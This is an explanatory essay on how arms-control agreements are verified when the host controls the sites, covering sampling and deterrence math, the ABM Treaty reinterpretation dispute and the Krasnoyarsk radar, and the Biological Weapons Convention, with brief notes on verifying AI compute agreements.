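# Verifying arms-control and compute agreements when one party controls the sites

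## What verification does, and how an agreement can lose its content

In an arms-control agreement, states promise to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons or military activities. Verification means checking whether they keep that promise. Governments gained most of their experience of verification with nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons during and just after the Cold War. Researchers now draw on that experience for possible agreements on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

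Almost everything worth checking is at a site that one of the parties owns or controls, such as a missile base, chemical plant or data centre. That party is the host, and the state or organisation that checks its claims is the inspecting party. Because the host keeps the records and controls access to the site, it can continue to report compliance while the agreement loses content, meaning that the agreement restrains less of the host's conduct even though its text stays the same.

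### From a limit to its enforcement

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 500 missiles for each of two rival states. One state issues a declaration, a formal statement of what it has, where, and for what use. The declaration lists 480 missiles at four named bases. The rival monitors the bases by photographing them from orbit and sending officers to count the missiles. Monitoring yields only observations. Verification also includes judging whether the count fits the declaration and whether both fit the treaty. Enforcement is what the rival does if it judges that they don't.

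*Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the UN's disarmament research institute, splits verification into monitoring, analysis and determination. An international body may do the monitoring and analysis, but the other parties determine whether a party has broken the agreement. If it has, they can consult the offender, take the dispute to the UN Security Council or the International Court of Justice, or, as a last resort, suspend the agreement or leave it.

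No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators have to decide how much cheating they can tolerate. "Effective" verification can mean detecting any departure from the terms, as Tulliu and Schmalberger note, and that requires very intrusive access. It can also mean detecting only violations large enough to be dangerous, which requires less. *Verification in All Its Aspects*, an expert panel's report published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2008), leans towards the looser standard, under which parties should find evidence of a violation before it threatens the agreement's core security objectives. The UN's sixteen principles of verification, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1988 and Hinderstein lists in *Principles of Verification* (2003), call for "adequate and effective" verification but don't specify how much is enough.

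In practice, the amount of verification is often decided politically. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, points out that no seismologist had produced either figure. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

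### The tools

Most modern regimes begin with a data exchange, in which each host submits declarations and updates them at intervals. A declaration is useful even to a party that distrusts it. An inspector who counts 120 missiles at a base learns little without a declared figure to compare with the count. A missile found at an undeclared base is suspicious whatever the national total.

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under a schedule or quota that the agreement sets. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request. Unlike a routine inspection, it implies an accusation. Tulliu and Schmalberger add that some agreements let the host refuse a challenge inspection.

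Managed access is the set of rules that lets a host shield unrelated secrets while inspectors check one claim. For example, the host might cover equipment with a sheet and let inspectors measure only its length. Continuous monitoring uses resident inspectors, cameras, seals or sensors between visits, often at a factory gate, where they can check everything that leaves.

National technical means are the satellites, seismic stations, signals interception and other methods that a state uses to monitor a host without entering its territory. The host cannot stop this monitoring by refusing entry, but it can conceal activity from satellites by building a roof over it. Some treaties therefore forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them.

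Routine visits and continuous monitoring apply to sites that the host has declared. Only challenge inspections, national technical means or luck can uncover an undeclared site, where limited activity could go unreported. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, depends partly on tips from national intelligence services to find such sites.

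### How content goes missing

An agreement can lose content in at least six ways without anyone amending a word.

- A party rereads a clause. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the development and testing of space-based defences built on new technologies, work that earlier administrations had taken it to forbid.
- The host moves or relabels what the agreement limits. Before signing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union shipped thousands of tanks east of the Urals, beyond the treaty's area, and it later counted some army units as naval infantry.
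- Checks stay confined to declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited the facilities it had reported.
- The host withdraws access. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.
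- A legislature writes an exemption into domestic law. The US statute of 1998 that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds.
- Technical change makes a fixed threshold obsolete. A rule for training runs above a set number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up a run) covers less each year if better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer of them.

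Better monitoring helps with only some of the ways an agreement can lose its content. It can help expose an undeclared site, where the agreement's wording is clear but the facts are missing. Another satellite would not settle a dispute over a reinterpreted clause or relabelled tanks that may be in plain view, because the parties already know the facts and disagree about what the wording covers.

### What treaty law requires

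Treaty law has rules for disputes about wording. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 obliges parties to perform a treaty in good faith (Article 26) and bars them from invoking domestic law to justify a failure to perform it (Article 27). Under the main rule of interpretation, in Article 31, a treaty must be read in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

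The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of subsequent practice that establishes one. A United Nations report to the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that works to codify international law, counts both among the "authentic means of interpretation". Under Article 32, the negotiating record can be used only to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning when it would otherwise be ambiguous, obscure or manifestly absurd.

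The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. This matters less than it might, because states treat its rules of interpretation as customary law. *International Law Rules on Treaty Interpretation* examines the post-Brexit trade agreement between the European Union and Britain, which refers to "customary rules of interpretation", including those codified in the Convention.

The law is stronger against some of the six routes than others. Article 27 directly addresses the domestic exemption. A statute may bind a country's own officials, but it does not excuse the country from its obligations to the other parties. Good faith, together with the treaty's object and purpose, counts against renaming an army division to escape a limit on armies. A host cannot change a limit just by ignoring it, because subsequent practice has to show that the parties agree. But if a rival watches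 the relabelling for years without protest, the host can argue that the rival did agree.

The law offers little help when a threshold becomes obsolete. A number in a treaty is read literally, so a developer who trains a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold has probably complied. The remedy is to provide for updates in the agreement from the start, as Baker suggests for compute thresholds. The parties, rather than a judge, usually decide what the agreement means, so a government with a strained reading may never have to defend it in court.

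### The arithmetic of sampling

For disputes about facts the inspecting party has to look, and it can seldom look at everything. Suppose a host hands over a large set of records and a fraction f of them are false. Inspectors draw records at random and examine each one well enough to recognise a false one. A single check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

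P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 50 checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false record, and 300 checks have about a 95% chance. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is large, so 300 checks work about as well on a million records as on a hundred thousand. Rarer lies take more checks to find. If only one record in a thousand is false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

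All this assumes that the false records are in the pile. Let c, the coverage factor, be the chance that the violation lies within what inspectors may sample at all. Then

P = c × [1 − (1 − f)^n]

| Random checks (1% of records false) | Chance of detection, c = 1 | Chance of detection, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | just under 50% |

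The term in square brackets can approach 1 but never exceed it, so no number of checks can raise the result above c. Inspecting again the next year does not help either if the forbidden work stays where inspectors may not go.

Even 0.5 may be too high for c, because a host that has read the inspection protocol knows which buildings it covers and can put the forbidden work in another one. In that case c falls towards zero, however careful the sampling is. This is why control of the site matters so much. The inspecting party can increase n with more money and staff, but to raise c it needs a right to enter new places or a source of information that the host does not control.

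The nuclear record fits the formula. Baker reviewed the main verification systems in nuclear arms control and found that the strongest of each type had no known major failure, although a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. The older IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

### When detection deters

Detection does most of its good in advance, by changing the host's mind. In the simplest version cheating does not pay when

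p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L is what exposure would cost the host and G is what it would gain by cheating. If poor coverage holds p at 0.5, the penalty must be worth more than twice the gain. At p = 0.1 it must be worth more than ten times the gain. And if the other parties have no stomach for a response, L is close to zero and perfect monitoring deters nobody. The UN panel made the same point in asking for "clear and assured consequences".

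Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out a fuller condition in a model of two states, one of which could arm in secret. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the host's temptation to cheat. An effort to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the host gets W, compared with the V it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. It is the most the other state can offer for compliance, and therefore the most it can take away. S is weighted by the probability that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapon appears (λ) or because the effort has not yet succeeded and monitoring detects it, with probability τ.

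To illustrate with invented numbers, let S be 20, k be 1, W − V be 60 and δ be nearly 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must catch it about 17% of the time. If the chance is 20%, that rises to about 44%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring, and so do weapons that resemble civilian goods, because the resemblance lowers τ.

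### Why an honest host may refuse

More access can raise a low τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if access did the host no harm, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. They argue that arms control is rare because access does harm the host. A team that searches a base for banned missiles also learns its layout, the state of its defences and perhaps the best way to attack it.

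A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be transparent enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum for τ. It must also reveal little enough else that the inspecting party would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection regime can meet both requirements, even if neither side wants to cheat.

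Between the world wars, for example, the great powers managed to limit battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies or newspapers would report it. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. A factory for airliners could switch to bombers, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused because it wanted to hide its weakness. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would find dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

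Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq after 1991 mainly to stay alive. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing plots against him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as proof that the programmes continued.

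Refusing an inspection is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. It indicates cheating only to the extent that cheats refuse more often than honest hosts do, and a host with valuable secrets near the inspected item will refuse either way. But not every claim of secrecy deserves belief. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet leadership came to think that its generals' objections owed more to bureaucratic secrecy and incompetence than to real military risk. Partly for that reason, and partly because negotiators designed narrower inspections, the trade-off between inspection and secrecy went from being seen as severe to being seen as mild within a few years. A trade-off that can change that fast depends partly on what hosts choose to claim, which makes the theory harder to test than it appears from its algebra.

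How severe the trade-off is depends on what else is near the limited item. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material, which requires inspecting a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could require inspecting many military bases. A data centre shares features with both cases. It is large and hard to hide, but the War on the Rocks article notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes together. Even a bare log of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and an adversary could store the log and analyse it later with better tools.

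A neutral inspector might ease the problem by reporting only whether the host complies. The other party would have to trust the inspector to publish evidence of cheating, and the host would have to trust it to keep spies off its team.

### Who inspects, and how

States have mostly preferred to do the inspecting themselves. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day research sprint on its database of arms-control agreements, and several teams published counts. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) uses the same 99 mechanisms but assigns them to 31 agreements.

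In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with many parties, they do so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty handles 26% and an existing outside organisation handles 21%. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in two-party treaties. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions get wider access to areas, whereas rival states examine particular items more deeply.

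Challenge inspection, the tool best suited to raising c, is rare. The data contain 13 challenge verifications, nine of them conducted by institutions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to invoke formal challenge inspections, even when they have the right to, if the suspect has a great-power patron. For AI, they propose that an anomaly in compute use automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation.

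Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. The US-Soviet START I treaty of 1991 scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the team thinks politics explains the outliers better than danger does, because the top scores went mostly to treaties between two rivals with equal reason and equal power to demand access from each other. The team chose how to weight the features,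 and different weights would change the ranking. The scores also rate a treaty's provisions rather than whether countries carry them out, so New START ranks second, at 56.84, even though Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

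## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a new reading and a forbidden radar

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited systems for shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per country.

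Each side held back from attacking because it expected devastating retaliation. If one side built a national missile defence, the other would add missiles to get through it. David Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, credits the treaty with largely preventing an expensive and destabilising race of this kind.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each side monitored the other by national technical means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. Questions about compliance went to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

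Two of the treaty's restrictions caused most of the disputes in the 1980s. Under Article V(1) each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Under Article VI(b) neither could build new radars for early warning of missile attack "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can detect incoming missiles but contributes little to defending the interior. Radars also take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a large one in the wrong place would be an early sign that a party was preparing to defend its whole territory.

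The delegations also initialled side agreements, published in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Agreed Statement D concerns future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created them, specific limits would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. Agreed Statement F exempts large radars used to track objects in space from a general limit on radar power.

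### The broad interpretation

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, many of them space-based. The treaty allowed research, but Article V(1) stood in the way of testing anything in orbit. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of defences that used new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. Days later, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that this reading "came to light" while officials were examining the treaty to find the limits on SDI research. Officials who want a treaty to allow more are more likely to read it that way, but their reading may still be correct.

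Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal case. It ran roughly as follows.

1. Article II defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated the list as a limit on the definition.
2. If so, the ban in Article V on space-based and mobile "ABM systems or components" covers only those three kinds of equipment.
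3. Lasers and other exotic devices then fall under Agreed Statement D, which speaks of their being "created" and defers any specific limits to later talks. Creating something includes developing and testing it.
4. The negotiating record confirms this, because the Soviet delegation had resisted American proposals for tighter limits on future weapons.

The negotiating record was the administration's best argument. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote the secret *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* the day after McFarlane's broadcast. In it, he described the Soviet Union as having only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying futuristic systems. If Moscow never agreed to a ban on testing lasers in space, Washington could not have enforced one, and the United States would have been observing a restriction that only its own officials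 had stated. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a directive Reagan issued on 11 October, concluded that the older American account of the treaty reflected hopes more than anything the two sides had agreed.

### What the text supports

Leon Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, compared the definition with wording the drafters could have used. "Any current system" would have excluded lasers, and "whether based on current or new physical principles" would have included them. The drafters instead wrote "currently consisting of", which does neither. Irish objected that Sofaer's version works only if one inserts an "and" before that phrase. He was also unpersuaded by John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser in 1972, who said the negotiators had added the phrase to show that the definition was not confined to existing technology. Irish favored the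 narrow reading, with some doubt, because a treaty of unlimited duration that was meant to help end the arms race could hardly do so if it ignored new weapons.

The treaty's wording gives the narrow reading more support than that. Agreed Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems", which makes little sense if the term covers only the equipment of 1972. The administration also accepted that the treaty forbade deploying exotic defences. Sofaer wrote in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* (February 1987) that Article I governs the deployment of any system. But Article I, like Article V, refers to "ABM systems", and Article II defines the term once for the whole treaty, so the broad reading treats a laser in orbit as an ABM system when it is deployed but not when it is tested.

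Agreed Statement D has a purpose even if Article V already covers lasers, though supporters of the broad reading could argue otherwise. Article V never banned developing and testing defences at fixed sites on land, so a party could lawfully test a ground-based laser at an agreed range. Agreed Statement D stops the party from deploying that laser until both governments have settled the limits. Its opening words fit this explanation well, because they refer to the obligation not to deploy systems except as Article III allows.

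Most of the senior American negotiators rejected the new reading. Rhinelander thought it made the 1972 bargain absurd, because the Soviet Union would have permanently given up its advantage in mass-producing existing defences while leaving the United States free to use its advantage in inventing new ones. According to Koplow's summary of their *Harvard Law Review* article, Abram and Antonia Chayes found no support for the new reading in the text, the negotiating record or the parties' later practice. Senator Sam Nunn, who had access to the classified record, also called it historically inaccurate. He gave weight to what a senior Pentagon official told the Senate in 1972, when it was considering the treaty.

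Outsiders had a harder time judging the negotiating record because it was secret. The government proposing the new reading also held the American evidence about the old one, which put it in much the same position as a host that controls the site. The State Department eventually declassified selected portions and let senators see the rest, or as much of it as the department could collect.

### What the new reading would have allowed

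Reagan's directive called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one for the time being. According to Irish, Secretary of State George Shultz hinted at resignation during the argument that produced this compromise. Nitze had pointed out that the planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted the narrow reading.

Staying within the treaty's limits restricted testing. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that engineers had designed a test called Delta 181 to intercept its target and then had to redesign it to miss.

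Switching to the broad reading offered less than the public argument suggested. Sofaer explained in a February 1987 memorandum that it helped only with certain tests of certain devices. Many of the planned tests used vehicles that destroy a warhead by hitting it, and those tests would be lawful only if the administration could also show that such a vehicle was not a "missile". In December 1987 the National Security Council staff ordered an opinion on whether the vehicles counted as "other physical principles". Sofaer told Shultz in *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* that the opinion was considered necessary to justify tests that the Pentagon apparently meant to put in its next budget.

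A looser reading also frees the other side. A reporter asked Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office had originated the reinterpretation, whether the Soviets could now develop and test exotic weapons too, and he agreed that they could. Koplow observes that the United States had declared a permissive rule to be the law while holding itself to a stricter one, which left the Soviet Union legally freer than the United States was in practice.

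Congress then used the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 to limit funding for SDI tests to a list that everyone accepted as consistent with the narrow reading. The treaty therefore continued to restrain American conduct, although the administration now described its own restraint as a policy it could change.

### Who may change a treaty's meaning

In March 1987 Sofaer told senators that when they consent to a treaty, they consent to "the treaty that was made", whatever explanations they have received. Two months later he set out what became known as the Sofaer doctrine. Under it, a president could depart from what earlier officials had told the Senate unless the Senate had generally understood the point, the officials had clearly intended it, and the Senate had relied on it.

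This position has a serious argument behind it. Testimony to an American committee does not bind Moscow, so if it bound the president, the United States could end up with obligations that its rival did not share. Koplow answers that this mismatch arises only when the executive has told the Senate something different from what it negotiated, and that the executive can avoid it by describing the treaty accurately. He also notes that senators seldom debate points that everyone accepts, so under the doctrine the most settled parts of a treaty would have the least discussion on record and be the easiest to overturn.

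Koplow separates four situations in which a president and the Senate may come to disagree about a treaty:

- **Misrepresentation.** The president knowingly conceals or misstates a term. American law then includes what the Senate was told, while the other country owes only what it agreed to.
- **Later alteration.** The Senate hears an accurate account, and a later president gives the treaty another meaning. If the original meaning had become settled, the president cannot change it alone.
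- **A known gap.** The negotiators leave a point open because they cannot agree on it or want to move quickly.
- **An unforeseen gap.** Nobody notices the ambiguity until later.

With either kind of gap, neither country has an obligation on the missing point, and a president's first reading of it is an interpretation rather than a reinterpretation.

The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed along with the ABM Treaty, barred both sides from adding launchers for "heavy" missiles, but the delegations could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States issued a unilateral statement that any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one would count. The Soviet delegation openly disagreed, but Henry Kissinger still publicly called the statement a "safeguard". The Soviet Union soon tested the SS-19, which was larger than existing light missiles but smaller than heavy ones. Members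 of Congress felt deceived, but the United States eventually conceded that there was no violation. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, contained an agreed definition.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans chemical weapons in war, went better. The United States had signed it but not ratified it, and by 1970 the remaining dispute was whether it covered tear gas and herbicides. The Ford administration said it did not, but promised as a matter of policy not to use them first in war, with a few exceptions. Senators asked what would stop a later president from dropping the promise. Fred Iklé, head of the US arms control agency, replied that there was no formal legal obstacle, but that the Senate's consent depended on the policy and breaking it would have grave political consequences. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously, and the policy was still in place when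 Koplow wrote fifteen years later.

To decide whether a meaning has become settled, Koplow weighs eight factors, none of them usually decisive alone. Applied to the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, they come out roughly like this:

| Factor | Bearing on the 1985 reading |
|---|---|
| What the Senate said when it consented | Mixed: by one estimate, only about six senators fully understood the clauses on future weapons |
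| What officials had told the Senate | Against: Nixon later confirmed that his administration had presented the narrow reading |
| The other party's attitude | Against: the Soviet Union rejected the new reading |
| Support in the text and record | Disputed, with the text leaning against |
| The parties' later practice | Against: in 1985 Nitze saw no evidence that either side had breached the narrow reading |
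| Size of the change | Against: it would have opened a whole class of space weapons to testing |
| Whether it adds duties or releases them | Slightly in favour: releasing a duty is easier to justify |
| Changed circumstances | Arguable: supporters cited new technology and Soviet violations |

Koplow acknowledges that someone could accept this method and still defend the broad reading, for example by arguing that the 1972 testimony was too muddled to settle the question.

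### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

One of the Soviet violations that supporters had in mind was a very large new radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, which an American satellite detected in July 1983. Construction had been under way for several years by then, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The site was far from the national border. The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have exempted it under Agreed Statement F.

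Soviet officials knew the explanation was false. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI(b), because its antenna faced across Soviet territory to cover missiles approaching from the north-east. He added that the Americans had received many explanations about space tracking and were disputing them.

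In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic members of Congress spend four hours at the unfinished site. They came home saying that there was no violation "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). According to Asia Times, their later report judged the radar unlikely to be meant for directing a missile defence, which was the Pentagon's fear, but found that as an early-warning radar it broke the letter of the treaty, if not its spirit. An invitation of this kind is a poor substitute for a right to inspect, because the host chose the time of the visit and the visitors saw a half-built shell.

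The Soviet government stopped building the radar. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offering to dismantle it if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for a set period. Moscow also transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences but left the building in place. The United States kept demanding that the radar be destroyed.

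In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The leadership had already decided to dismantle the station. Shevardnadze said this gave Moscow the right to press its own complaint that the United States was breaching the same treaty by modernising its radars in Greenland and England.

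### What a satellite could not settle

Satellites detected the radar late. They showed its location and the direction it faced, but the Americans had to infer its purpose until Soviet officials admitted it six years after the discovery. Even so, the treaty specified where such a radar could stand, and the Americans could base their argument on a physical structure that Moscow could relabel but not move.

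Unlike the radar, the broad interpretation gave the Soviet Union nothing to photograph. The Soviet Union learned of it because McFarlane announced it on television. If a government adopted such a reading in a secret memorandum, other countries would see no sign of it until the government ran a test. Even tracking the test would not have settled what Article V meant.

Nitze saw in October 1985 that the two disputes were connected. Agreed Statement F exempts space-tracking radars without qualification, so the United States had to read it in light of the whole treaty to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation. But it had to read other sentences in isolation to free SDI from the treaty's limits. Nitze warned that it was "not self-evident" that the country would gain from reading sentences in isolation, since doing so would strengthen the Soviet defence of the radar.

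### Guarding against a changed reading

The Standing Consultative Commission existed partly for such disputes. Its mandate covered compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", and it could consider amendments. But it was a forum for two governments and could not rule against either. It was useful when both wanted an answer, as with the SS-19, which the two sides discussed there until the SALT II negotiators took up the definition. American officials raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Commission in 1983, to little effect. The Reagan administration announced its new reading without first reaching agreement on it there.

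Precise wording agreed by both sides was a stronger safeguard than a unilateral statement like the one on heavy missiles. In January 1972 the American delegation asked whether the ban on mobile land-based systems ruled out every launcher and radar that was not of a permanent, fixed type. The Soviet delegation confirmed in April that both sides understood the ban this way, which settled a question that a unilateral statement would have left open.

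Some negotiators also wanted numerical thresholds for exotic weapons. In another *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the Office of the Historian, Nitze and Rhinelander, who were on opposite sides of the public controversy, agreed that the central question was what counted as a "component". Nitze had discussed thresholds with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov under which a laser would count as a component once it reached a certain capability. The model was the treaty's limit for large radars, which multiplies average power in watts by antenna area in square metres and sets the threshold at three million. The two governments never adopted such thresholds for lasers.

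The Senate added a third safeguard, within the United States, when it considered the INF Treaty in 1988. That treaty eliminated US and Soviet ground-based intermediate-range missiles, and senators did not want it reinterpreted as the ABM Treaty had been. They voted 72 to 27 to make their consent conditional on the United States interpreting the treaty according to the understanding the president and Senate shared at the time, based in part on what officials had told the Senate. A different interpretation would require either an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new agreement. The hearings also exposed an ambiguity about future types of missile, similar to the one in the ABM Treaty, and the two governments resolved it in an exchange of diplomatic notes before ratification.

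Reagan ratified the treaty and then wrote to the Senate that he could not accept any reduction of presidential power through the condition. Nunn replied that a president could not change the condition, or any other law, with a letter. Koplow thinks the condition only restated what the Constitution already required. It bound only the United States, and only for that treaty. But a future president who wanted to reinterpret the treaty would need the approval of legislators who remembered the original reading.

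The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. Four years later the United States and four former Soviet republics signed agreed statements on which shorter-range missile defences the treaty did not restrict, but these never took effect. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002 after the six months' notice that Article XV required. This time the United States gave up the treaty openly to build defences, and Russia could respond. Krepon notes that Russia abandoned START II, which would have tightly limited its land-based missiles.

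## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspectors, one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, has no inspectors. It limits germs and toxins according to their intended purpose, whereas the ABM Treaty, signed six weeks later, limited interceptors and radars, which a satellite can photograph. Under Article I of the BWC, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

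The drafters chose a test of purpose because a flat ban on anthrax would have stopped work on anthrax vaccines. But a laboratory developing a vaccine grows the bacterium and exposes animals to a mist of spores in a sealed chamber to test whether the vaccine protects against inhaling them. A weapons laboratory does the same things with the same equipment. Judging compliance therefore often means judging intent, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* points out. Quantity is easier to check, but bacteria multiply so fast that a government can keep a few vials and an idle fermenter instead of a stockpile.

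Governments disagreed early on about who should make this judgement. Switzerland joined with a reservation that it would decide for itself which items counted as weapons, equipment or means of delivery. The United States objected that no state should reserve that decision to itself. In its view, the convention covered items whose design showed either that they could have no use except the banned one or that they were intended to be capable of it. Few items would meet those criteria, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

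The United States itself later relied on the purpose test. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials said both projects were defensive because they showed what an enemy could do. That may well be true, but a foreign inspector who found the bomblet would have had only the officials' word that its purpose was defensive.

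### Telling a weapon from its civilian counterpart

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so calling biology "dual use" explains little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. High integration therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

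Four things make a technology's military uses easy to distinguish from its civilian ones: a different physical appearance, a separate development path, a visible pattern of deployment, and slow conversion from civilian to military use. Long-range missiles became easy to distinguish from space rockets around 1970, when the superpowers put the missiles in hardened silos and kept launching the rockets from well-known open pads. Biology does poorly on all four. The agents are microscopic, their development overlaps with medicine, their deployment has no visible sign comparable to a silo, and a vaccine plant can quickly switch to producing them.

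Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies into 29 cases, counting some technologies in more than one period. They call low distinguishability with high integration a "dead zone", where detecting cheating would take more access than states can safely give. They put biotechnology in this zone from 1953 onwards. The BWC is the only agreement states reached in the dead zone, and it has no verification.

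### A weapons programme inside a drug agency

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts and membership records. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a new offensive programme, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. A top-secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that would do much of the work. The Soviet government was already violating the convention when it signed it in April 1972.

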